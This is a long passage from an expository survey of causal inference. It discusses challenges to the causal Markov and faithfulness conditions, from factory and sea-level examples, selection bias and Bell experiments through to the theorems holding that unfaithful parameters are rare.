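Gebharter and Retzlaff accept the examples as described and argue that the graph is missing something non-causal. They reason that if every dependence comes from some structure, and the causal structure does not account for the dependence in these examples, then part of the structure must be non-causal. They attribute the dependence to "distribution conditions", which are laws or background rules that fix how parts or quantities are divided once the common cause occurs. The rule is conservation of mass in the brick example, and in the factory example it would be a chemical law under which the original compound can only split into both substances together.

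They represent the dependence with a dashed double-headed arrow between the two effects and treat it formally like a hidden common cause. Conditioning on the process does not block this arrow, so the enlarged graph permits the dependence. The arrow also gives the right prediction that changing the chemical has no effect on the pollutant, because an outside influence on the chemical and the dashed arrow both point into the chemical, which makes it a collider.

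Schurz prefers to weaken the Markov condition. In his version, a common cause of this kind screens off its effects when it is absent but does not have to when it is present. Gebharter and Retzlaff object that this leaves open whether the remaining dependence has any explanation. But their own arrow explains little more, since it marks where some law must be at work without identifying the law. Both proposals concede the same point to Cartwright by giving up the original claim that direct causes alone account for all the dependences among a causally sufficient set of variables.

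Their example of a rich uncle does not support their case. The uncle's will leaves four million dollars to a nephew and six million to a niece, but after his death a coin toss decides whether anyone carries out the will. Given the death, each inherits with probability 1/2, and both inherit with probability 1/2, not the 1/4 that independence would imply. The coin toss is an ordinary event that anyone could record, and its outcome screens off one inheritance from the other, as the circuit does in the television example.

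Some non-causal dependences arise for a simpler reason: the two variables are not about separate things. If a dart lands at random on a board, and region A lies inside region B, then a hit on A is always a hit on B. The throw does not screen off one event from the other, but nobody would count this against the Markov condition. The encyclopedia entry points out that it is hard to say in general which events are distinct enough for the condition to apply. Regions that only partly overlap pose the same problem, but a rule that excluded every overlap would exclude every correlation, because any two correlated events correspond to overlapping sets of possibilities.

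Gebharter and Retzlaff suggest that FCI should also work when such dependences are present, but they admit that it could not tell them from hidden common causes. With the imperfect sensors, FCI would keep the edge between the chemical and the pollutant, with circles at both ends. Interpreting that edge as a hidden common cause gives the right answer about interventions on either substance, but it would mislead someone who looked for the hidden cause in order to control it.

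### Variables that are too coarse

The pool example suggests a general reply to counterexamples, which is to choose better variables. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) tests this reply on a system in which only the starting value is random. X takes each whole number from 1 to 100 with equal probability, and two other variables, Y and A, copy it. For example, X could be the position of a dial, and Y and A two displays that show its position. X is the common cause and screens off Y from A, as the Markov condition requires.

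Now suppose an investigator records only whether X is at most 40, using a variable Z that is 0 if it is and 1 if it is not. Z makes a difference to both screens, whose average reading is 20.5 when Z is 0 and 70.5 when Z is 1. But the two screens remain dependent given Z. When Z = 0, the probability that Y is 10 is 1/40, but when Z = 0 and A = 10, it is 1. PC makes the same mistake here as with the factory's perfect records. A determines both Y and Z, and Y determines both A and Z, so PC deletes both edges to Z and leaves the two screens joined.

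Beckers argues that the obvious remedy, adding a variable W that together with Z determines the dial's position, is impossible if the 100 positions are fundamental, meaning that none of them divides into finer real alternatives. Beckers also requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible, since otherwise nobody could intervene on one variable and leave the others alone. When Z is 1, W has to distinguish 60 positions, so it needs at least 60 values. When Z is 0, the same values have to cover only 40 positions, so at least two of them must give the same position. If the values of W describe real differences, that position is not fundamental.

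The argument depends on the uneven split. If Z had divided the dial at 50, W could be the position within each half, numbered from 1 to 50. Z and W would then be independent causes that together determine both screens, and the Markov condition would hold. So whether adding a variable like W to a coarse variable can restore the Markov condition may depend on an arbitrary choice of dividing point.

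An investigator could replace Z with X, or keep both and draw arrows from X to Z, Y and A. Beckers does not allow X and Z in the same model, because no one could set Z to 0 while the dial is at 70. Replacing Z with X does work. Beckers does not deny this, but objects that someone who has only Z, Y and A needs a way to know that Z is a bad variable. If the only evidence against Z is that it fails to screen off its effects from each other, then anyone who rejects Z for that reason is assuming the Markov condition in order to defend it, and no example could count against the condition. Beckers therefore proposes that both sides stop arguing about whether the condition is universal and look for criteria for good variables that do not presuppose it.

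San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* discusses a theorem published by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues in 1999, which shows that any probability space can be enlarged so that each of a finite set of correlations has an event that screens it off. The theorem guarantees only that such an event can be added to the mathematics, not that it corresponds to anything in the world, so it does not help defend the Markov condition.

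One criterion that meets Beckers's demand is that every way of bringing about a given value of the cause should have the same effects. Z fails this test because setting it to 0 by turning the dial to 3 makes the screens show 3, while turning the dial to 38 makes them show 38. "A collision" fails too, because a square hit and a glancing blow send the balls in different directions. If a detailed variable screens off its effects, any coarser version that passes the test also screens them off. But "smoker" covers people who smoke one cigarette a day and people who smoke forty, so the test would reject many of the variables that medicine and social science rely on. It also doesn't help with the factory, where by stipulation there is no more detailed variable.

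### Mixed populations

Merging values of a cause creates a dependence between its effects for the same reason that merging groups of people does. Suppose a population has two equal halves. In one half, X and Y each occur with probability 0.9, independently of each other. In the other half, each occurs with probability 0.1, again independently. In the whole population, X and Y each occur with probability 0.5, so if they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.25. They actually occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41.

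In general, if a fraction w of the population belongs to one group, and X and Y are independent within each group, the joint probability exceeds the product by

w(1 − w) × (difference in P(X) between the groups) × (difference in P(Y) between the groups)

which here is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Mixing therefore preserves independence only if at least one of the variables is equally common in both groups.

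The statistician G. Udny Yule warned in 1903, in a passage that Spirtes and colleagues quote, that pooling different groups can create a misleading association. Suppose half of all fathers and sons have some trait, only 10% of mothers and daughters do, and nobody inherits it. If an investigator pools equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter pairs, the trait appears in 30% of all offspring but in 43% of those whose parent has it, so it seems to be inherited.

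The Markov condition holds within each group, where the correct graph has no arrow between parent and offspring. The pooled distribution violates the condition for that graph. From the pooled data, PC would add an edge between parent and offspring, and an investigator who knows that parents come first would read it as inheritance. Spirtes and colleagues defend the condition by treating whatever determines group membership as an unmeasured common cause, which is sex in Yule's example. If the records include sex, PC finds that parent and offspring are independent given sex and deletes the false edge.

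A correlation can arise from group membership rather than from the cause a scientist hopes to find. Neuropsychologists study patients with Broca's aphasia, a speech disorder, partly to learn whether two mental skills depend on a shared capacity that brain damage has destroyed. Suppose scores on tests of the two skills are correlated among these patients. The sample may include people with different kinds of brain damage, and within each kind the scores may be independent. In that case, the common cause is just the kind of damage, and the correlation is no evidence of a shared capacity.

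Spirtes and colleagues prove that in linear systems, the strength of each influence can vary between individuals without creating new correlations, provided that these strengths vary independently of one another and of everything else in the model. For example, a drug may work better for some patients than for others without adding a spurious edge. New correlations can arise, however, when a single difference between people changes the typical values of several variables.

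### Rising sea levels and bread prices

The philosopher Elliott Sober has used a similar pattern to attack Reichenbach's principle directly. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the centuries. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), Sober argues that two quantities that rise steadily for unrelated reasons will be correlated, so that a correlation can exist without a common cause. San Pedro reproduces the figures:

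| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.6 |

Both series are above their averages in exactly the last four years. If we choose a year at random, the probability that both are above average is 1/2, while the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4. The correlation would persist in a longer record as long as both quantities kept rising. Sober accepts that the data mix different populations, one for each period, but counts the case as a failure of the principle because the correlation is real and has no common cause.

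The economist Kevin Hoover replied in 2003 that the figures show an association in the sample, not a dependence between probabilities. A series is stationary if its probabilities stay the same over time, and these two are not, because their averages keep rising. The proportion of heads in many coin tosses is evidence about a fixed probability. But if the sea level is high in half of eight years, that proportion doesn't estimate a fixed probability, because a high level was very unlikely in year 1 and nearly certain in year 8. Sea level and bread prices would be dependent if, in any given year, an unusually high sea for that year made unusually expensive bread more likely, and nothing in the example suggests that it does.

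San Pedro doubts that this settles the matter, because the eight years can be treated as a single probability space. Daniel Steel did something similar by modelling the data as a mixture of periods, which yields a genuine dependence. The two replies seem compatible. Choosing a year at random defines a distribution in which sea level and bread price are dependent, and this pooled distribution violates the Markov condition. But it describes the choice of a year, not the processes that raise seas and prices. A graph of those processes needs a separate variable for each year's sea level and each year's bread price. It consists of two unconnected chains and satisfies the condition if the yearly disturbances are independent.

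A search program cannot detect this. If an investigator enters the eight years as eight independent cases, PC puts an edge between sea level and bread price. Adding the year as a variable removes the edge, provided that the fluctuations around each trend are independent and the sample is large enough to show it. The output then links both quantities to the year. But the year stands in for the separate causes of each trend and does not itself raise seas or prices, so calling it a common cause would concede much of Sober's argument.

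Investigators often remove the trend by working with the changes from one year to the next. In Sober's table, the correlation between the two series is 0.99, but the correlation between their yearly changes is 0.47. The lower correlation depends on a single year, when the sea rose by 3 and bread by 4, because the sea rose by exactly 1 in every other year. With only seven changes, it could easily be due to chance. When two quantities really do move together over the long run, however, this method discards the evidence of that connection.

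The encyclopedia entry suggests that this defence may exclude too much. The defence relies on the yearly figures not being independent samples, but nights at Reichenbach's theatre company aren't independent samples either, because someone who is ill tonight is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Hoover's version of the reply avoids this problem. The leading man's illnesses last a few days, but his chance of being ill need not drift from one season to the next, so over many nights the proportions settle to stable probabilities, which they never do when there is a trend.

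Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, criticises both attempts to explain away the example and claims that it makes no practical difference, and he proposes a different version of the principle. Investigators can at least learn from Hoover's reply what to check before they trust a correlation between two series.

### Selection on a common effect

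A sample can also create a dependence if the variables under study affect a case's chance of entering it. This happens when the theatre manager keeps records only for cancelled performances. When the food is good, each actor is ill with probability 10%, independently of the other, so at least one is ill on 19% of nights, and the records cover only those nights. In the records, the leading man is ill on 53% of nights overall, on 10% of nights when the leading lady is ill, and on every night when she is well.

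The mechanism has not changed, and the Markov condition still holds over all nights but fails among the recorded ones. Run on these records, PC keeps the edges from the food to each actor and adds one between the actors. Because the dependence is negative, a careless reader might conclude that one actor's illness protects the other.

*Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson 2013; originally a 1995 paper) distinguishes selection bias from sampling error. Larger samples reduce sampling error, but ten thousand cancelled performances would mislead the manager as badly as a hundred. The paper represents selection by a variable S, which equals 1 for every case in the sample. An investigator can test whether X and Y are independent given Z and S = 1, but not whether they are independent given Z alone.

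Spirtes, Meek and Richardson assume that the population from which the data come was selected from a larger one. They apply the Markov condition to that larger population instead (all nights, in the theatre example), and to a larger set of variables that includes S. They also assume that the causal graph is the same for selected and unselected cases, which can fail, for instance if a drug affects survival only in women and the sample contains only men.

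FCI still works under these assumptions, but an edge between X and Y may now stand for a direct influence, a hidden common cause or a selection effect of the form X → S ← Y. Some patterns of independence still guarantee that one variable causes another, or that it does not, whatever the hidden causes and the selection. The manager's three variables form no such pattern, so FCI joins every pair of them and puts a circle at every end. The output does not even show that the food makes the actors ill.

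## Quantum correlations and the choice between the two conditions

Quantum physics provides the counterexamples to the Markov condition that are hardest to dismiss as imaginary or badly described. Physicists can prepare two particles in an entangled state, a joint quantum state that cannot be separated into one state for each particle. Measurement results on the two particles can then be more strongly correlated than any common cause that screens off one result from the other would allow. No ordinary causal graph can explain these results while satisfying both the Markov condition and faithfulness.

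### The Bell experiment

The physicist John Bell derived a limit on such correlations in 1964. According to *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026), Bell's version assumed perfect correlations, which no real experiment achieves, and in 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt (CHSH) published one that experimenters could use.

A source sends one particle to a station on the left and its partner to a station on the right. At each station, a random number generator picks one of two measurements, setting 0 or setting 1, and the measurement gives +1 or −1. After many rounds, the experimenters calculate, for each combination of settings, the proportion of rounds in which the two results agreed minus the proportion in which they disagreed. The CHSH score adds these differences for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) and subtracts the one for (1,1). The score is high when the results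 usually agree for the first three combinations and usually disagree when both settings are 1.

In the natural causal graph, something the particles share from the source is a common cause of both results, and each setting influences only the result at its own station. For example, the particles might carry a plan that fixes their answers in advance. Let a₀ and a₁ be the left particle's answers to its two settings, and b₀ and b₁ the right particle's. The plan's score is

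a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

The right particle's two answers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Every plan therefore scores 2 or −2, and a mixture of plans cannot average more than 2. The same limit holds when the answers are partly random, provided the common cause screens off one result from the other, because each answer in the formula then becomes an average between −1 and 1. *Bell's go theorem* (2026) attributes to Arthur Fine the general result that a mixture of fixed plans can produce any correlations that such random answers can. The argument also assumes that the settings are independent of the common cause, which is why experimenters choose them at random.

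No plan can give the desired result for more than three of the four combinations. Quantum theory predicts higher scores than any plan can reach. For the best choice of measurements, the results agree with probability 0.85 for each of the first three combinations and disagree with probability 0.85 for the last. Each combination then contributes about 0.71 to the score, for a total of about 2.83, the quantum maximum.

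Experiments confirm that scores exceed 2. Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, entangled two circuits 30 metres apart. They chose the settings and completed both measurements before light could cross the gap, so no ordinary signal could have carried one station's setting to the other. The score over more than a million trials was 2.0747 ± 0.0033. The first experiment to close all the main loopholes, in 2015, used electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016). In *Violation of Bell Inequality with Time-Energy Entangled Photons* (2026), the score exceeded 2 by 4.3 standard deviations over 10.2 kilometres of open air.

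Storz and colleagues counted every trial, because discarding some can create a false violation, as in the theatre manager's records of cancelled performances. Suppose that each pair of particles carries a hidden guess about the left setting, and that the left particle goes undetected when the guess is wrong. The guess is then correct in every remaining trial, so the right particle's outcome can be matched to the left setting, and the score can reach 4 without any entanglement. Detection is a collider between the guess and the setting. *Bell Inequality Violations Without Entanglement?* (2025) traces one reported violation to this kind of bias, using a model with only local causes that gives essentially the same probabilities as the experiment.

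### Giving up the Markov condition

One response to scores above 2 is to keep the natural graph and accept that the common cause does not screen off its effects from each other. Cartwright's early examples against the Markov condition came from quantum mechanics, but the debate with Hausman and Woodward moved to the chemical factory example, which was easier to dismiss as fiction.

Suppose that an unstable molecule splits in two by chance, and the halves fly apart along one of two lines. Momentum is conserved, so the direction of one half fixes the direction of the other, as with the masses of the broken brick, and the molecule's earlier state does not screen off one direction from the other. Philosophers who side with Cartwright argue that all the serious candidates for such common causes, including radioactive decay, atoms that emit light and collisions that create particles in pairs, are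 cases of entanglement. When chance selects one of several joint outcomes, quantum theory can describe the system beforehand only with an entangled state.

Their argument that entangled states violate the Markov condition assumes an objective-collapse theory. In such theories, the quantum state completely describes the pair, and measurement makes that state jump at random to one in which each particle has its own definite properties. The replies that worked for pool balls and televisions therefore fail here. There is no more detailed cause to find, because the state is already complete, and no missing intermediate step, because the entangled state lasts until the two separate states begin.

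Hausman and Woodward proposed in their 1999 article that the two measurement results are one event spread over two places, because nobody can intervene on one result without acting on the other. They compared this to a radium atom that emits an alpha particle, which consists of two protons and two neutrons. The emission of the protons and the emission of the neutrons are not separate effects that need a common cause. If the measurement results are a single variable, no correlation between distinct variables remains, and the Markov condition holds.

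Cartwright's side can answer that whether the two results allow separate interventions depends on what "result" means. If a result is the reading on a display, anyone can push one pointer without touching the other. If it is a particle's state some time after the collapse, a magnet can change one particle and leave its partner alone. Only the states at the instant of collapse cannot be intervened on separately, and quantum theory describes even those as two complete and independent states. Unlike the parts of an alpha particle, the two particles need not be bound together or even close to each other. Cutting a piece of string is a better comparison. The left and right pieces are distinct, even though nobody can stop the cut from producing one without also stopping it from producing the other.

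This answer is convincing about the particles but does not quite rule out the redescription. If the collapse is one event, it comes before both displays and screens off one from the other, as the circuit does in the television. The dispute is therefore about the instant of collapse, where Hausman and Woodward's use of interventions to tell variables apart conflicts with the quantum description. Hausman and Woodward also suggested that the results might be two events with a non-causal connection. A collapse is a poor candidate for that connection, since it ends the only link the particles had.

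Whether the Markov condition fails also depends on the interpretation of quantum theory:

| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Does a common cause fail to screen off? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective collapse | The state is complete and jumps at random | Yes |
| de Broglie–Bohm | Particles always have positions, which determine the results together with the quantum wave | No, it only seems to if one leaves out the positions |
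| Many worlds | Nothing collapses, and each result occurs in some branch | Only from the viewpoint of one branch |
| Quantum Bayesianism | An observer revises beliefs, which is all that the state expresses | Only in the observer's beliefs, not in the world |

Bell experiments do not settle which of the four interpretations is right, since all four are consistent with the same correlations. The quantum cases are thus much stronger counterexamples to the Markov condition than the factory, but they refute it only for someone who accepts objective collapse.

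### Giving up faithfulness

The other response is to keep the Markov condition and add arrows to the graph. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, prove that every such graph violates faithfulness. Their proof uses independences that hold in every Bell experiment. The two settings are independent, and each result is independent of the distant setting given the local one. The second fact means that nobody can send a message by choosing a setting. The proof runs as follows:

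1. These independences imply that each setting is also unconditionally independent of the distant result. Faithfulness therefore rules out any arrow or hidden common cause between the two settings, or between a setting and the distant result.
2. An arrow from the left result to the right result would open a path from the left setting to the right result, whatever connects the left setting to the left result. The same holds in reverse, so only a hidden common cause can link the two results.
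3. An arrow from a result back to its own setting would open a path from that setting, through the result and the hidden cause, to the distant result.
4. Only Bell's graph remains, possibly with a hidden common cause of a setting and its own result. Under the Markov condition, its score cannot exceed 2.

In a small model where the left setting influences the right result faster than light, a coin toss at the source fixes the left result as +1 or −1. The right result matches it with probability 0.85, unless both settings are 1, when it matches with probability 0.15. This model reaches the quantum score. If the coin is fair, the right result is +1 half the time whatever the left setting is, so the influence doesn't show up in the right results alone. If the coin instead lands on +1 in 60% of rounds and the right setting is 1, the right result is +1 in 57% of rounds when the left setting is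 0 and in 43% when it is 1. The person on the left could then send messages faster than light. The right result is independent of the left setting only because the coin is exactly fair, just as the pill is independent of thrombosis only because its two effects exactly cancel.

Other proposals avoid influences faster than light. In one, called superdeterminism, a hidden cause affects the settings as well as the results. In another, a setting influences the particles' shared past. Wood and Spekkens show that both proposals also need tuning, because a path connects a setting to the distant result, yet the two must be statistically independent. Hausman and Woodward's single event has the same problem. Both settings influence it and it influences both displays, so their redescription satisfies the Markov condition but violates faithfulness.

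The de Broglie–Bohm theory also needs tuning, but Antony Valentini's version offers a physical reason for it. The particles have settled into an equilibrium, as a gas does, and in equilibrium they can't be used to send signals faster than light. This makes the violation of faithfulness less arbitrary, but it also implies that matter slightly out of equilibrium could carry such signals. Wood and Spekkens's theorem therefore doesn't rule out faster-than-light influences, but anyone who defends them has to explain why they should always be hidden.

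*Classical causal models for Bell and Kochen-Specker inequality violations require fine-tuning* (2017) extends the result to single systems. Jason Pearl (not Judea Pearl) and Cavalcanti prove it for any number of stations or joint measurements in *Classical causal models cannot faithfully explain Bell nonlocality or Kochen-Specker contextuality* (2019). One of their examples has nine measurements in a three-by-three grid, each with result +1 or −1, and an experimenter can perform any row or column together. Quantum theory predicts that the results in every row and in the first two columns multiply to +1, while those in the third column multiply to −1. No nine fixed values can do this, because the product of all nine would be +1 by rows and −1 by columns. For single systems, the proof needs faithfulness and a further assumption, that a measurement behaves the same in the model whether it is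 performed with its row or its column.

Constraint-based search cannot detect any of this. Wood and Spekkens compare an experiment that scores above 2 with a similar one that does not, using slightly unequal entangled states to avoid accidental independences. The independences are the same in both. A search that allows hidden common causes, such as FCI, therefore returns Bell's graph for both, although that graph cannot produce the first set of data. The evidence against the graph is in the strength of the correlations, which the search does not use.

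### A quantum replacement for the Markov condition

A third response changes the rule for what a common cause does. Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, keep Reichenbach's idea that every correlation has a causal explanation but replace the requirement of screening off. Their argument parallels the theorem about independent noise. Quantum systems take the place of variables, and unitary evolution, the reversible change that quantum theory prescribes for undisturbed systems, takes the place of deterministic functions. Suppose that system A is the complete common cause of systems B and C, and that B and C have separate, independent sources of noise. Then

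ρ(BC | A) = ρ(B | A) × ρ(C | A)

This has the same form as the ordinary equation for conditional independence, but each ρ is a matrix that describes how one system evolves into another, not a table of probabilities. The order of multiplication usually matters for matrices, but here both orders must give the same answer.

In a Bell experiment, A is the pair as it leaves the source, and one part travels to each station. The equation allows scores above 2 with no arrow between the stations and no tuning. An ordinary common cause could not produce such scores. Wood and Spekkens point out that if the pair's quantum state were an ordinary variable, it would have the same value in every round, and a constant cannot make two results correlated. In a quantum causal model, a system whose state is fully known can still produce correlation.

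Allen and colleagues derive the equation for a single common cause and then adopt a similar rule for all graphs by definition. The derivation assumes that quantum evolution is always unitary, which objective-collapse theories deny, so someone who rejects the Markov condition because of collapse cannot accept this justification for its replacement. Wood and Spekkens had warned that such a framework needs an argument that it explains the correlations and is not just a mathematical device. Work on such frameworks continues, and *Quantum violation of Causal Friendliness in the instrumental scenario* (2026) describes a broad research programme, prompted partly by experiments whose results violate the classical condition in networks other than Bell's.

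### Medicine and economics

The quantum cases give an epidemiologist or an economist almost no reason to distrust the Markov condition. Allen and colleagues show that their condition reduces to the ordinary one when systems lose the quantum features that distinguish them from classical variables. Large, warm objects lose these features quickly through contact with their surroundings. Storz and colleagues had to cool a 30-metre link to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero to entangle their two circuits. Blood pressure and wages also depend on huge numbers of separate microscopic events, so the same chance event will rarely lie behind two such variables. Exceptions are easy to recognise. A PET scanner, for example, detects pairs of photons from single events in the patient's body, and its designers rely on the correlation.

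Bell's mathematics matters more to these fields than the physics does. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) links his limit to the bounds that statisticians calculate for trials in which some patients do not take the treatment they were assigned. Suppose that 60% of patients assigned to a drug take it and recover, while 60% of those assigned to the control group obtain the drug anyway and do not recover. If assignment affected recovery only through the drug, at least 60% of all patients would recover when they took it and at least 60% would not, which is impossible. Assignment must therefore affect recovery in some other way, for example because patients know which group they are in. A search that uses only independences could not discover this, because the graph without the extra route implies no independences among assignment, treatment and recovery.

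## The argument that faithfulness fails only by coincidence

Wood and Spekkens object to causal accounts of the Bell results that work only for finely tuned parameters. The usual defence of faithfulness applies the same standard to every field, including medicine and economics. If a causal graph leaves a path open between two variables, they can be independent only if the strengths of several influences have exactly the right values. Defenders of faithfulness regard such a match as a coincidence that investigators may ignore until they have reason to suspect it.

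### Stability

Pearl calls faithfulness "stability". An independence is stable if it persists when the model's parameters change. In the pill example, let a be the effect of pill use on pregnancy (−0.5), b the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis (0.8), and c the direct effect of pill use on thrombosis (0.4). Pill use and thrombosis are independent because c + ab = 0. If a were −0.51, their covariance would be −0.008 and the independence would disappear. In the rival graph, where pill use and thrombosis both cause pregnancy, the two are independent whatever the coefficients are. Someone who finds the independence in data and prefers stable explanations therefore chooses the rival graph. That choice is wrong here, so anyone defending this preference has to argue that such cases are very rare.

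Pearl illustrated the preference for faithful models with a photograph of a chair. A second chair might stand exactly behind the first, but nobody would suppose so. Steel (2006), in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*, objects that a small chair is easy to hide behind a big one, whereas two cancelling influences have to match exactly. Steel instead compares cancellation to one child leaving a bathtub while another gets in. If the water level stays constant throughout, we would naturally infer that nobody moved, because the two children's movements would have had to offset each other exactly.

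### Why unfaithful parameters have zero volume

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines turned this intuition into a theorem about linear models with normally distributed noise. Each combination of parameter values is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The pill model has six parameters, namely the three coefficients and the variances of the three noise terms. If the variances all equal 1, as they did in the example, three dimensions are enough. The graph implies no independences, so each of the six that could hold between two of its variables would violate faithfulness:

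| Independence | Holds only if |
|---|---|
| Pill use and pregnancy | a = 0 |
| Pill use and pregnancy, given thrombosis | a = bc |
| Pill use and thrombosis | c = −ab |
| Pill use and thrombosis, given pregnancy | c = 0 |
| Pregnancy and thrombosis | b(1 + a²) = −ac |
| Pregnancy and thrombosis, given pill use | b = 0 |

The example's values satisfy only c = −ab. The general proof has four steps:

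1. Every independence that the graph does not imply requires some polynomial in the parameters to equal zero, as in the table. This is because covariances are sums of products of coefficients and variances.
2. The polynomial is not zero everywhere, because some parameter values make the two variables dependent.
3. The points where such a polynomial equals zero have no volume. Once a and b are fixed, for example, only one value of c out of a continuum satisfies c = −ab. These points form a curved sheet with no thickness.
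4. A graph with finitely many variables allows only finitely many extra independences, and finitely many sets without volume have no volume together.

If the parameters were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, meaning one that gives zero probability to any set of zero volume, the resulting distribution of the variables would be faithful to the causal graph with probability 1.

*Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek 2013, originally a 1995 paper) proves the same for variables with finitely many values, whose parameters are the probabilities of each variable given its parents. For example, the bell that rings 90% of the time when two fair coins match and 10% of the time when they differ is independent of the first coin only because the second coin is fair. If the second coin landed heads 51% of the time, the bell would ring 50.8% of the time when the first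 coin landed heads and 49.2% of the time when it landed tails. Meek's original proof of the second step relied on a property that distributions of two-valued variables do not always have, and Meek repaired the proof in a 1998 dissertation.

### Dense and open sets of distributions

These theorems cover only models that a finite list of numbers can describe. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, remove that restriction. Since no standard notion of volume exists for the space of all distributions, they work with a distance instead. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For any DAG, take all the distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for it. Boeken and colleagues prove that the faithful ones are dense and open in this set:

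- Dense means that every distribution in the set, including every unfaithful one, has faithful distributions as close to it as we like.
- Open means that every faithful distribution has some distance around it within which all the others in the set are faithful too.

The density of faithful distributions does not by itself show that unfaithful ones are rare, since the rational and irrational numbers are both dense among the real numbers. But the faithful distributions also form an open set, so every region, however small, contains a smaller region with no unfaithful distributions, just as every part of a plane contains a smaller part that a given line misses.

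The pill example shows why faithful distributions are dense. Suppose that in a small fraction λ of women, chosen at random, the direct effect of the pill on thrombosis is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The covariance of pill use and thrombosis is then 0.1λ, which is not zero, and the new distribution lies within λ of the old one. The general proof likewise blends every mechanism with an alternative, making a separate random choice for each. A single choice for all of them would mix two populations and could violate the Markov condition, as in Yule's example of parents and children. Faithful distributions are also open because, as Steffen Lauritzen showed in a 2024 publication, if distributions that share a conditional independence approach a limit in total variation, the limit has that independence too. So if two variables are dependent in one distribution, they are also dependent in every distribution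 close enough to it.

Investigators usually assume a narrower class of models, and the general result may not hold within it because the nearby faithful distributions may lie outside the class. Boeken and colleagues therefore treat conditional exponential families separately, which include linear models with normal noise, models of variables with finitely many values, and many others. Under regularity conditions, if at least one combination of parameter values is faithful, the faithful combinations are dense and open and the rest have zero volume. The two older theorems are special cases of this result.

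The results also hold when some variables are unmeasured, as FCI allows, if we require faithfulness only among the measured ones. Any independence among measured variables that violates faithfulness also violates it in the full graph, so leaving variables unmeasured cannot add failures.

Openness depends on the choice of distance, however. Measurements have finite precision, so a more practical standard, called the weak topology, counts two distributions as close if they give nearly the same average for every bounded, continuous function of the variables. Faithfulness is not open in this topology. Suppose that treatment and recovery are dependent given blood pressure, in a graph that joins all three. Now replace the twentieth decimal place of each patient's blood pressure with 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 if not. No instrument could detect the change, but the exact blood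 pressure now determines the treatment, so treatment and recovery are independent given blood pressure. The two distributions are still far apart in total variation, because the twentieth digit is now always 0 or 1, whereas before it was 0 or 1 only about a fifth of the time.

Boeken and colleagues recover openness in the weak topology by limiting how high and how steep the probability densities can be, which excludes information hidden in distant decimal places. Under these limits, some tests give the right answer about every conditional independence once the sample is large enough. With such tests, PC and FCI eventually reach the correct output for a dense and open set of models. The limits are an extra assumption about the world, though a mild one for quantities like blood pressure.

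### Separate mechanisms

Pearl expects parameters to lie off the surface c = −ab because separate mechanisms vary independently. Geometry alone does not justify that expectation. The coefficient a belongs to the mechanism for pregnancy, while b and c belong to the mechanism for thrombosis. If the way the pill suppresses ovulation is unconnected to the way blood clots, nothing makes c equal −ab.

In *Conditional Independencies under the Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, Lemeire (2016) connects the argument that faithfulness fails only by coincidence with Janzing and Schölkopf's principle that mechanisms share no information. This principle rules out exact cancellation between coefficients that are long, arbitrary numbers.

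The principle is more lenient than faithfulness, however, and Lemeire and Janzing (2013) propose it as a substitute in *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*. They assign positive probability to every parameter value that has a finite description, instead of assuming that parameters are drawn from a continuum, so simple values such as 1/2 are likely to occur. On this view, the independence between each coin and the bell is unsurprising, because a fair coin and a bell that treats heads and tails alike are both simple. Lemeire and Janzing therefore reject the premise of the zero-volume argument but keep its conclusion for cancellations that involve complicated numbers.

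The example of the dog bite and the bomb does not fit the argument either. The man presses the button equally often with or without the bite, and the bomb responds equally to either hand. Each equality concerns a single mechanism, and neither has to be adjusted to match the other. Both are exact, so the parameter values that satisfy them have zero volume, but the second has an obvious explanation, since the button responds to pressure regardless of which hand applies it. The separateness of mechanisms therefore makes cancellation between routes look like a coincidence, but it does not make every failure of faithfulness look like one.

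### What the probability of a parameter means

Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, asks what it could mean to call cancellation improbable, since within one population the coefficients are fixed and only the variables vary. Weinberger answers that a coefficient varies in the sense that it depends on another variable in a larger model. For example, the pill's effect on pregnancy might depend on the hormone dose, and its effect on clotting might depend on diet.

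If dose and diet are independent, any cancellation is a coincidence. If they are dependent, the Markov condition requires a causal explanation: one influences the other, they have a common cause, or the sample was selected on a common effect. The investigator must then include the variable responsible, to satisfy causal sufficiency and avoid selection bias. Once it is in the graph, pill use and thrombosis are dependent overall, unless the two routes cancel for every value of that variable.

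This turns some failures of faithfulness into failures of other assumptions, which investigators already have to consider. But an investigator who has not measured the extra variable still gets the wrong graph from the search.

Weinberger also points out that "coincidental" does not mean "improbable". Two coins that each land heads 90% of the time will probably both land heads, but it is still a coincidence when they do. Coefficients can cancel in the same way. Suppose b is always 0.8, a is −0.25 or −0.5 depending on the brand of pill, and c is 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the country. If all four combinations are equally common, a and c are independent, yet the routes cancel in half of the combinations. So even if Pearl's appeal to separate mechanisms shows that cancellation is coincidental, it does not show that cancellation is improbable.

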